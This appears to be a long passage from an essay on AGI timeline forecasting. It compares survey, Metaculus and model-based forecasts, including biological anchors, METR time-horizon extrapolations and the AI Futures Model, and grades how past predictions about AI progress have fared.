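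LEAP has no earlier date for AGI to compare with 2050, so the best evidence of how the panel's views have moved comes from a question on AI's overall impact by 2040, which the Forecasting Research Institute asked in both 2025 and 2026. The question uses Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, on which credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The institute reports that, among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Individually, 74 percent stayed within one level of their first answer, 15 percent moved up by more than a level and 11 percent moved down by more than a level.

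Superforecasters have changed their forecasts much more, over a longer period. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a four-month tournament that the institute held in 2022 with 169 forecasters, 80 of them superforecasters. The superforecasters gave a 21 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that AGI existed. Superforecasters' LEAP answers in 2026 imply a chance of more than 40 percent by the same year. The forecast has roughly doubled in four years, although the later one depends on a panel's opinion instead of Bostrom's and the two groups of superforecasters are not identical.

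### The Metaculus crowd

Metaculus has kept its question on "general AI" open since 2020, and its users' combined forecast changes whenever enough of them revise their own. To count, a single system must meet four conditions:

- fool expert judges in a two-hour conversation that may include text, images and audio
- score well across a broad academic exam, averaging at least 90 percent
- solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt
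- assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, when connected to a suitable robot

These four conditions are odd measures of general intelligence by 2026 standards. The exam and the programming problems are close to trivial for the best models. Assembling the model car is hard but has little to do with office work. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 can assemble a few kinds of toy almost every time, but only after training on those toys. The robot condition could therefore delay the Metaculus date well past the arrival of AI that does all cognitive work. But a system could also meet all four conditions and still be a mediocre lawyer, which wouldn't meet LEAP's definition. This partly explains why the Metaculus date is 2033 and the LEAP date is 2050.

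Sarma and colleagues report that the Metaculus forecast went from about 50 years away to five years away by 2025, a much bigger change than in any of the surveys. It then moved later, to around November 2033 by early 2026, according to *The AGI Timeline* (2026), a roundup of predictions by the business site ABC Money. This second-hand figure predates the year's mathematical results and what METR learned at Anthropic. The reversal is still informative, because other forecasters also pushed their dates back in 2025. Metaculus users can revise their forecasts in either direction within weeks, while a survey that takes 21 months to appear misses any changes of opinion in that time.

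### Why informed people differ by twenty years

In November 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would come in 2027 "after all". The LEAP experts' date for AGI is 23 years later. The survey's timing explains a little of the gap, because panel members answered before the Navier–Stokes proof, the Riemann hypothesis and METR's report on Anthropic. Some would surely give earlier dates now, as Dwarkesh Patel has.

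Underestimating recent progress probably doesn't explain most of why the experts' AGI date is so late. The institute also asked when AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. If GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person about 40 hours, and the tasks it completes 80 percent of the time are four to six times shorter, as with earlier models, AI had more or less reached that point by late 2026. If the experts moved their other dates four years earlier to correct for this, their AGI date would still be 2046.

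What separates the two camps is the wait *after* AI becomes good at software. LEAP's experts put 20 years between reliable eight-hour software tasks and AGI. The AI Futures Project puts much less time there, because it expects automated research to close the gap. People can agree on how much research remains and still get very different dates from this one assumption. Suppose that AGI is 20 years away at today's pace of research, and that the pace doubles every d years. AGI then arrives after T years, where:

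$$\int_0^T 2^{t/d}\,dt = 20$$

| How fast research speeds up | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| Not at all | 20 |
| Doubles every five years | 9.6 |
| Doubles every two years | 6.0 |
| Doubles every year | 3.9 |

METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as a year earlier. This fits the last row if the speed-up continues. If it was a one-off, AGI would be about ten years away in this example. METR's figure covers only well-specified tasks, while LEAP's definition includes occupations where a good result is hard to specify. A forecaster who thinks AI will improve slowly at such work can accept METR's whole report and still expect AGI in the 2040s.

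LEAP's members have considered the feedback loop, since the institute devoted one of its waves to AI research and development. Many seem to doubt that it will be strong enough. They have reasons to be sceptical of dramatic forecasts in general. One academic recalls in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that a stranger at a 2017 meeting opened a conversation by asking when the intelligence explosion would happen. The academics there disliked such questions because their field had gone through "AI winters", periods when it had a bad name for promising too much, and they had learned to prefer rigorous results to predictions. Superforecasters are similarly cautious because they usually start from how often comparable events have happened, and nothing comparable to AGI ever has.

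That caution has been a good habit for most of AI's history, but it could be a bad one now, because a feedback loop that has only just begun leaves little trace in the historical record. The same academic also observes that AI researchers struggle to name a task that AI won't do soon, and that some who expect it to surpass people at everything seem to live as they did before.

The two camps have also seen somewhat different evidence. METR's staff and Anthropic's own researchers saw material that Anthropic cut from METR's public report, while a professor on the LEAP panel has to decide how far to trust their summary. People with private evidence often expect faster progress, which is a reason for outsiders to move their dates earlier. But those people also chose to work on AI's near future, many because they already expected it to be dramatic. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly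 freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world in which many premises remain contested; Ajeya Cotra and Paul Christiano, who both issued warnings in November, are married. When several forecasters from such a circle agree on a date, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had never met.

The past revisions are a reason to doubt the later dates. Researchers' HLMI date has moved earlier in every AI Impacts survey, by 19 years in all, and superforecasters have roughly doubled the probability they give to AGI by 2050. Someone who expects to give an earlier date next year should give it now, and by that standard both groups have probably been too slow to revise. This doesn't make 2027 correct. People with the earliest dates have also revised in both directions, as Kokotajlo did when he moved his forecast later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026.

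## Models that calculate an arrival date

Surveys collect the dates people predict, but usually not their reasoning. A few forecasters have written their reasoning out as a calculation. They choose something that powerful AI needs, such as computation, estimate how fast the supply is growing, and work out when there will be enough. Other people can then change an input and see how far the date moves.

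### Computation borrowed from biology

Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, produced the best-known early calculation in 2020, when she worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates when "transformative AI" might arrive, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Nobody knew how much computation it would take to train such a system, so Cotra based her estimates of it on biology.

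Cotra's lowest anchor started from the computation a human brain does in its first 30 years of life, equivalent to about 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 10¹⁵ a second. Her highest was the computation that all animals' nervous systems performed over the course of evolution, about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of the anchors in between were estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network about as powerful as a brain. She gave each anchor a probability, so her result was a spread of dates.

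The other half of the calculation is what a developer can afford. In simplified form, the wait T in years is

$$T = \frac{\log(R/C)}{\log(s \times h \times a)}$$

R is the computation required with the algorithms of 2020, and C is the largest training run that a developer could afford that year. The other three are yearly growth factors: s for spending, h for computation per dollar, and a for the efficiency of algorithms. Suppose C is 10²⁴ operations, spending doubles every two years, and computation per dollar doubles every two and a half. The wait then depends on the other two inputs:

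| Required computation | Algorithms improve 30% a year | Algorithms improve 200% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ operations | 16 years | 8 years |
| 10³⁵ operations | 29 years | 15 years |
| 10⁴¹ operations | 44 years | 23 years |

Making the requirement 100 billion times larger delays the calculated arrival date by less than 30 years, because the amount a developer can buy grows exponentially. An error in the growth rate changes the date more than an error in the requirement does.

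Cotra's median was around 2050, and her largest error was in predicting how fast algorithms would improve. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the writer Scott Alexander, who found her close on spending and the price of computation. But she had expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, and they improved by about 200 percent. Over ten years, the first rate makes training 14 times as efficient and the second about 59,000 times. Her 30 percent figure came mainly from a single paper about progress on one image-recognition task.

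In 2022 Cotra moved her median estimate for the arrival of transformative AI to about 2040. She had come to think that AI able to automate much of AI research would count as transformative, and that training it might take less computation than she had assumed.

This method uses computation as a proxy for everything else that intelligence might need. If Yann LeCun is right that developers are training the wrong kind of system, they could use 10³⁵ operations and still not get superintelligence.

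### Extending the time horizon

Biological anchors take almost no account of what current AI can do, whereas an extrapolation of METR's time horizon starts from it. In March 2026, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at about 16 hours. A working month is about 167 hours, so the number of doublings between them is

$$\log_2\frac{167}{16} \approx 3.4$$

That takes about 12 months if the horizon doubles every 105 days, which is close to the recent pace, and 24 months if it doubles every seven months, as in the original trend. The faster trend predicts a horizon of 54 hours by September 2026, and the slower one predicts 29 hours. GPT-6 Astra came out that month with a horizon of roughly 40 hours, but METR's margins of error are too wide for one model to show which trend is right.

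A month-long horizon is also an arbitrary threshold. The next table uses the same starting point but varies the length of task that AI must complete and how reliably it must do so. It assumes that the 80 percent horizon is one-fifth as long as the 50 percent horizon.

| Required horizon | Doublings | At 105 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month, 50% success | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
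| One working year, 50% success | 7.0 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| One working year, 80% success | 9.3 | November 2028 | August 2031 |
| Three working years, 80% success | 10.9 | April 2029 | July 2032 |

Nobody knows which row corresponds to an Automated Coder. Until early 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project used the last row. By August, his group was unsure whether any finite horizon would be long enough.

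The doubling time may also change. If the first doubling takes d months and each one after that takes r times as long as the one before, then n doublings take

$$T = d\,\frac{1-r^{n}}{1-r}$$

months. Take the last row of the table, with a first doubling of 105 days. If each doubling is 10 percent shorter than the last, the date moves from April 2029 to early 2028. If each is 10 percent longer, it moves to mid-2031. After three doublings these curves are only about a month apart, which is much less than the uncertainty in a single horizon. By the time the data could tell them apart, much of the forecast period would be over.

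One reasonable argument for a steepening curve is that a person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one. But a curve with r = 0.9 fits an infinite number of doublings into less than three years, so choosing it largely determines the arrival date.

### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a model that adds feedback, so that better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. It works in four steps:

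1. **Effective computation.** This is the amount of computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a new method halves the computation needed to reach some level of ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective computation.
2. **Coding.** As effective computation grows, AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model combines the work of AI and human engineers into a single amount of coding labour. An Automated Coder arrives when AI can cover the full range of tasks.
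3. **Research taste.** Coding labour and chips together determine how many experiments a company can run, and taste determines how much it learns from them. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland both assume that top researchers' taste is worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. AI's taste improves with effective computation until it produces a Superhuman AI Researcher.
4. **Feedback.** More research makes the software more efficient, which raises effective computation and returns the model to the second step. Since August 2026, a company in the model has had to train a new system before it benefits from better software, which makes very sudden jumps less likely.

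The group runs the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges that each forecaster chooses, which produces a spread of dates. Some of these ranges are very wide. One input is how many times faster research would go if a company had unlimited coding labour but no more chips than now, and its 90 percent range runs from 2 to 201. Even perfect coding agents would only double the pace of AI research at the low end, but they would transform it within months at the high end.

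The model originally used time horizons to date the Automated Coder, so its date also depended on the uncertain shape of the time-horizon curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one input, whether each doubling is harder or easier than the last, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. It suggests that time horizon may be too poorly defined to settle that input, and that estimates of how much AI speeds up work would give a narrower range. METR's own model treats coding and research taste as a single skill, which leaves fewer inputs to guess, but the model can't show what happens after a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives.

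In August 2026 the AI Futures Project adopted much the same remedy. It conceded that time horizons had "huge weaknesses" for this purpose and gave more weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the group extrapolates the amount above 1. If uplift is now u, the excess doubles every d months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of U, the wait is

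$$T = d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's estimates were u = 2, d = 5 months and U = 20, which give a wait of 21 months and a date around May 2028. Other values give quite different waits. Anthropic's staff had reported a fourfold uplift in April, and a correction for how far Mythos Preview was above the usual trend gave a doubling time of 3.5 months. Those figures give nine months. Kokotajlo considered 1.04 a rough lower limit for the present uplift, based on METR's trial with programmers, and with a five-month doubling time it gives 44 months. The method avoids guesses about decade-long differences in the shape of a curve, but it depends on the present uplift, which people are bad at judging.

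The group also tried basing the forecast on revenue, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date using time horizon, uplift and revenue, which made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he estimated the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that it might have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views, though the forecasters mostly tried to set the inputs before looking at the results.

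### How the group's dates moved

The milestones change from row to row, so the table shows the group's direction better than the exact size of each revision.

| Forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (*AI 2027*) | Intelligence explosion, 2028 | Superhuman coder, 2030 | Starting point |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder, late 2029 | Automated Coder, 2032 | A new model with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
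| April 2026 | Automated Coder, mid-2028 | Automated Coder, mid-2030 | Faster growth in time horizons, and Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, end of 2028 | Superhuman AI Researcher, about 2030 | New ways to date coding automation; dates only slightly earlier |
| 10 November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher, 2027 | METR's study of Anthropic |

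A superhuman coder is similar to an Automated Coder but somewhat more capable. The August and November forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

When the scenario came out, Scott Alexander, a member of the team, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028. The newspapers that reported a retreat at the start of 2026 had treated 2027 as the team's median. The team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as faster than about 80 percent of the futures they imagined.

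The December revision caused a second misunderstanding. According to the AI Futures Project, the new model's date for full coding automation was three to five years later than the old model's. This compares the outputs of two models, and the forecasters had never simply adopted either as their own forecast. The old model's date for a superhuman coder was December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had allowed extra time for mistakes he couldn't identify. His forecast therefore moved by about two years.

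Three months later, the dates moved most of the way back to their previous values. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, adopted a new version of METR's measurements and added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate. The faster rate saves six weeks on every doubling, so it had a larger effect over the nine or ten that remained. But the change in required horizon shows how a calculated date can look like a measurement even when it depends partly on an impression.

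Kokotajlo and colleagues also gave some weight to the fast-growing sales of coding agents and to AI company researchers who kept predicting that research would soon be automated. As a further check, they compared events with the timetable in *AI 2027* and estimated that events were moving about 65 percent as fast. A critic writing for the newsletter Second Thoughts objected that this figure mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction, while measured uplift was only 17 percent of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the prediction. Revenue is better evidence than benchmark scores of how useful customers find the systems, but it doesn't show how much faster the companies do research.

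The August update changed the method more than the dates. Brendan Halstead, who published his own forecast for the first time, thought the model's forecast was overconfident, so he lowered the 70 percent chance it gave him of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 percent. Lifland set AI's research taste to improve faster in his version of the model after seeing unpublished results from P-Zero Research, a new evaluation group. The results suggested that Claude Opus 5 had about as much research taste as human experts on tasks that a program can mark.

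A reader pointed out in August that the gap between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates was as large as ever, even though they shared a model, read the same evidence and debated each other as part of their work. Their different inputs explain some of the gap. For instance, Kokotajlo assumes that AI's taste improves about 30 percent faster with effective computation than Lifland does. When another reader asked whether a further year of data would narrow the uncertainty, the AI Futures Project replied that on average it should. The range could still widen if progress were disappointing, because the probability would spread over more distant years.

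### The forecast of 10 November

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. With METR's benchmark estimate of 1.9, the arithmetic is roughly 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

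This is a much larger effect than making every employee 1.7 times as productive, because research also depends on chips. Under Tadepalli's formula, the company would need 2.6 times as much research labour to achieve it if computation stayed on its old path. The group compared this with *AI 2027* by reproducing the scenario's trend in its own model, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report on the forecast. In that reproduction, the pace reached 1.7 times the historical level only around April 2027, five months later than METR's estimate implies.

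The result surprised them. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up this large by November. The group responded in part by keeping the model and discarding every simulated future that didn't match METR's figure. It also tried several simpler methods, which gave these dates for a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Date |
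|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November | February 2027 |
| Recent rate of progress extended in a straight line until AI has the required research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that each point on the capability index provides | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
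| Tom Davidson's simple model of a software feedback loop | Some time in 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The straight-line result assumes only that the recent rate continues, without a feedback loop, so it makes the case for a date near 2027 stronger than the February figure alone would. The February date comes from the small fraction of simulations in which AI was already speeding up research this much, and growth in those simulations is usually very steep. When the group also required them to show a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, growth between May and November was less steep and the predicted dates moved later.

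Filtering in this way treats METR's estimate as certain, which a forecaster who trusted the August model would not do. Suppose this forecaster starts with a 4 percent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up, and thinks METR would report what it did 60 percent of the time if the speed-up were real and 10 percent of the time if it weren't. The chance that the speed-up is real then rises to 20 percent, which would justify a much smaller revision than filtering produces.

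The other possibility is that the August model was wrong. Its authors suspect so, but their preliminary search for the fault was inconclusive. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that there had also been a warning six weeks before METR's report, when Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. He found it strange that so many people were surprised.

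Most of the six methods use METR's findings about Anthropic or the company's own figures, so they are not six independent pieces of evidence. The 1.7 figure also depends on the 80 percent guess, which, as 凤凰网 notes, has much less public evidence behind it than the benchmark trend. If the overall speed-up were only 1.3 times, which METR would not have found surprising, the same arithmetic would put AI's contribution at 1.24 times and the August model would need little correction. Naam objects more broadly that such forecasts rely on benchmarks, while companies' records of real work show much weaker agents. That objection is weaker against METR's study, which also drew on interviews and internal records, but METR limited its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

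### Christiano, Mowshowitz and Erdil

Paul Christiano reached a similar level of alarm without a model of this kind. He heads the Alignment Research Center, formerly led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November 2026 he told Patel that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if development didn't slow down. His median could still be well after 2027. If the chance were also one in three in each following year, the median would be in the second half of 2028.

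His main argument is an analogy with mathematics. In a lecture that month, reported in BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he said that AI had produced more mathematical progress in October than there had been in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computation. But it also attracts far more money and effort, because automating it is a major goal of the AI companies. He saw no evidence that progress would slow within four years.

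The analogy is weakest for ideas that a company can test only by training a large model. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, says that no quantitative model or set of comparable events can give the probability of a related risk, an AI takeover, and that any number is somebody's subjective opinion.

Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the revisions went in the right direction but that some people have gone too far. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He notes that small differences in how quickly an exponential process accelerates can lead to very different dates. In *AI #194*, an issue of his weekly roundup, he advises readers to prepare both for a chaotic 2027 and for a 2029 in which things look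 mostly normal.

Ege Erdil, one of the researchers who corrected the Chinchilla formula, is more sceptical. Patel (2026) hosted a discussion between Erdil and Kokotajlo on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, and Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. A difference of 30 or so percentage points about the next two years can become a 13-year gap when each person names a single date, partly because the two dates refer to different events. Erdil still expects major advances by the end of 2027, including AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and AI that can control robots to fold laundry at about human speed.

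### What the model does with missing abilities

The AI Futures Model has no input specifically for continual learning, or for any other ability that critics say LLMs lack. Such a gap affects the forecast indirectly, through the measurements. Patel maintains that models' poor ability to learn makes them less productive. If he is right, it already reduces the uplift that engineers get from them today. Extending the uplift trend therefore means assuming that the gap will close, or matter less, as quickly as other problems have.

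That assumption could fail even if the trend continued for some time. If AI did 95 percent of an engineer's work instantly but could not do the rest, because it requires judgement built up over months on one project, the engineer would finish 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo associates that uplift with an Automated Coder. But the company would still need its engineers, and further improvement on the other 95 percent would not help. Halstead raised a similar worry in August about how soundly AI agents reason and how reliably they do what people intend. If technical skill can't substitute for those qualities and they improve more slowly, uplift will fall below the trend.

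A sceptic can represent this in the model by adding a long tail of coding tasks that AI learns to do much later than the others. The model can't produce a future in which people stay better at some coding tasks forever, because its authors consider that unrealistic and built it so that AI eventually does them all. They may well be right, since effective computation includes software improvements and a new learning method could be one of them. But the model assumes that AI will succeed, so it isn't evidence that scaled LLMs will get past the obstacle. It can only estimate when they would if the obstacle behaves like earlier ones.

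The model treats training data similarly, assuming that data improves in step with algorithms. Lifland guesses that modelling data separately would make the dates a little later, especially where AI systems can't generate good practice material for themselves. The model also omits some things that would make the dates earlier, such as AI that designs better chips or helps to build them faster. Halstead adjusts for some of these omissions by hand. He sets a maximum length for the step from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses top experts. In a quarter of his simulations he also sets a minimum of six months, in case research has unavoidable delays that the model leaves out.

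The November forecast's most doubtful assumption is about research taste. In the typical run that survived the filter, AI already had the taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. The P-Zero results support this, but they cover tasks that a program can mark. OpenAI's researchers still credited people with the main ideas behind that month's flagship model, and Epoch AI found the best models weak at open-ended research. These findings don't flatly contradict the P-Zero results, because a median researcher may not supply a company's main ideas either. But if AI's taste in open-ended research is well below the median researcher's, February 2027 is too early, even if METR measured the speed-up correctly.

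## How past forecasts and predictions have fared

People who give dates for superintelligence have also predicted benchmark scores, company revenues and mathematical proofs, and many of those predictions can now be checked. The results are a fairly good guide to who understood the recent pace of AI, but a poorer guide to who is right about 2030 or 2050.

### Predictions from before language models

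*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) covers 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common answer was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts, and like old predictions that had already failed.

The comparison with non-experts rested on a spreadsheet error, as Grace pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), and both researchers agree. They had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, so Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec counted as experts in some rows and as non-experts in others. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* includes Armstrong's recount by group:

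| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, though the data are sparse. The difference doesn't show that AGI researchers knew more, because people who think AGI is near are more likely to choose to work on it.

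Experts did reasonably well on narrower questions. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers to predict when AI would reach 32 specific milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their answers about seven years later and judged them "just right" overall. By then, AI could write school essays but couldn't yet fold laundry or master Angry Birds. But language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023, according to the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

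### The 2022 tournament

Of the 172 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute put to superforecasters and domain experts in its 2022 tournament, 38 now have answers, and four of those concern AI scores. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
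|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (a broad academic exam) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four outcomes depended on language models improving quickly, so together they were closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones. The experts were less surprised than the superforecasters. If the outcomes had been independent, the experts' figures would imply a chance of about one in 500 that all four would happen, and the superforecasters' figures about one in 32,000.

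Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. It actually cost $7.50. Their underestimates of AI progress therefore didn't come from a general doubt about new technology.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither group's individual forecasters beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the trend rule.

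### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel (LEAP) in August 2025. In October 2026 he compared his own and other people's forecasts with what had happened, and found that most had underestimated the pace of AI progress (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table combines his figures with the panel's published ones.

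| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026. Median expert: 75% by 2030 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
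| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most panellists: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

On the first two measures, Todd had been more optimistic than most of the panel. Only 23 percent of the experts had expected models to reach 90 percent on FrontierMath by 2030, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Todd blames his errors mainly on the sharp acceleration of 2024. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new, faster one, but the faster trend continued.

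Todd also reports that most panellists expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and that models got there in April. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the forecasts between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts from experts and superforecasters were slightly above three hours, at 3.4 and 3.5, and the public's was 3. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. That exceeded the public's median forecast, with more than seven months left for models to pass the other two.

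The experts' figure of 3.4 hours looks like an extension of METR's original trend. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Doubling every four months, which is nearer the recent pace, would have given about 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of six.

His claim that almost everyone was too slow needs one qualification, because forecasters did well on AI benchmarks in 2025. At the start of that year, AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows that their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7. They underestimated progress on cybersecurity tasks, forecasting 62 percent when the result was 82, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified, a software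 test, forecasting 88 percent when the result was 80.9. Their worst miss was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion in combined annualised revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion.

### The proof that came 28 years early

In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI solved one, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the same survey's halfway date for machines that do every task better than people was 2042. Such machines would presumably not need another twelve years to solve a famous open problem, so the respondents probably hadn't thought the two dates through together.

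Later forecasts were closer, but their dates were still too late. Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) records experts' answers from August and September 2025, a year before the proof. The experts gave a 10 percent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, and a 20 percent chance by 2030. Todd gave 7 percent by December 2027. On Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), the median forecast among 17 forecasters was December 2035, though that question also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof.

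Events that people give a 10 percent chance should happen one time in ten, so this result alone doesn't discredit the panel. The panellists' reasons are more revealing. Those with low forecasts often wrote that current methods could not do it because such problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs or an entirely new kind of AI. One quoted the president of the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, who had said in June 2025, 15 months before OpenAI's proof, that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about the problems.

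Panellists with high forecasts often cited Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might need a year or a year and a half. The solution took 20 months and came from a rival. Many on the panel had dismissed his remark as corporate talk or ignored it.

### Grading *AI 2027*

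The *AI 2027* scenario made numerical predictions that could be checked. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, a self-assessment, estimated how fast each measure was moving compared with the scenario. Averaged across categories of prediction, progress was about 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging across individual predictions gave 75 percent, but seven of the fifteen were about computing power, which the forecasters thought deserved less weight.

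AI 2027 predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent, about a fifth of the expected gain. The scenario also overestimated how much AI was speeding up research at the time of writing. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central version of the scenario's original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve. The two figures differ because the published graph contained an error.

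By August 2026 the authors estimated that progress was running at 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's predicted pace. Todd cites this figure when he calls the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts. Some of the rise may come from changes in which predictions they graded. They also graded their own predictions, although they published the unflattering results. Many readers thought the scenario extreme in April 2025, but a forecast that runs a quarter too fast is still far closer than one that puts a 2026 event in 2054.

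### Predictions that were too fast

Company leaders made bolder claims and missed more of their deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three prominent predictions for 2025 as wrong:

- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of the year
- Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce

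The site counts one of the five settled predictions it tracks as correct. That score does not show how often leaders are right, because the site picks the loudest claims, is anonymous and uses AI models to check its verdicts. The correct prediction, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, was Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of a bet with Paul Christiano.

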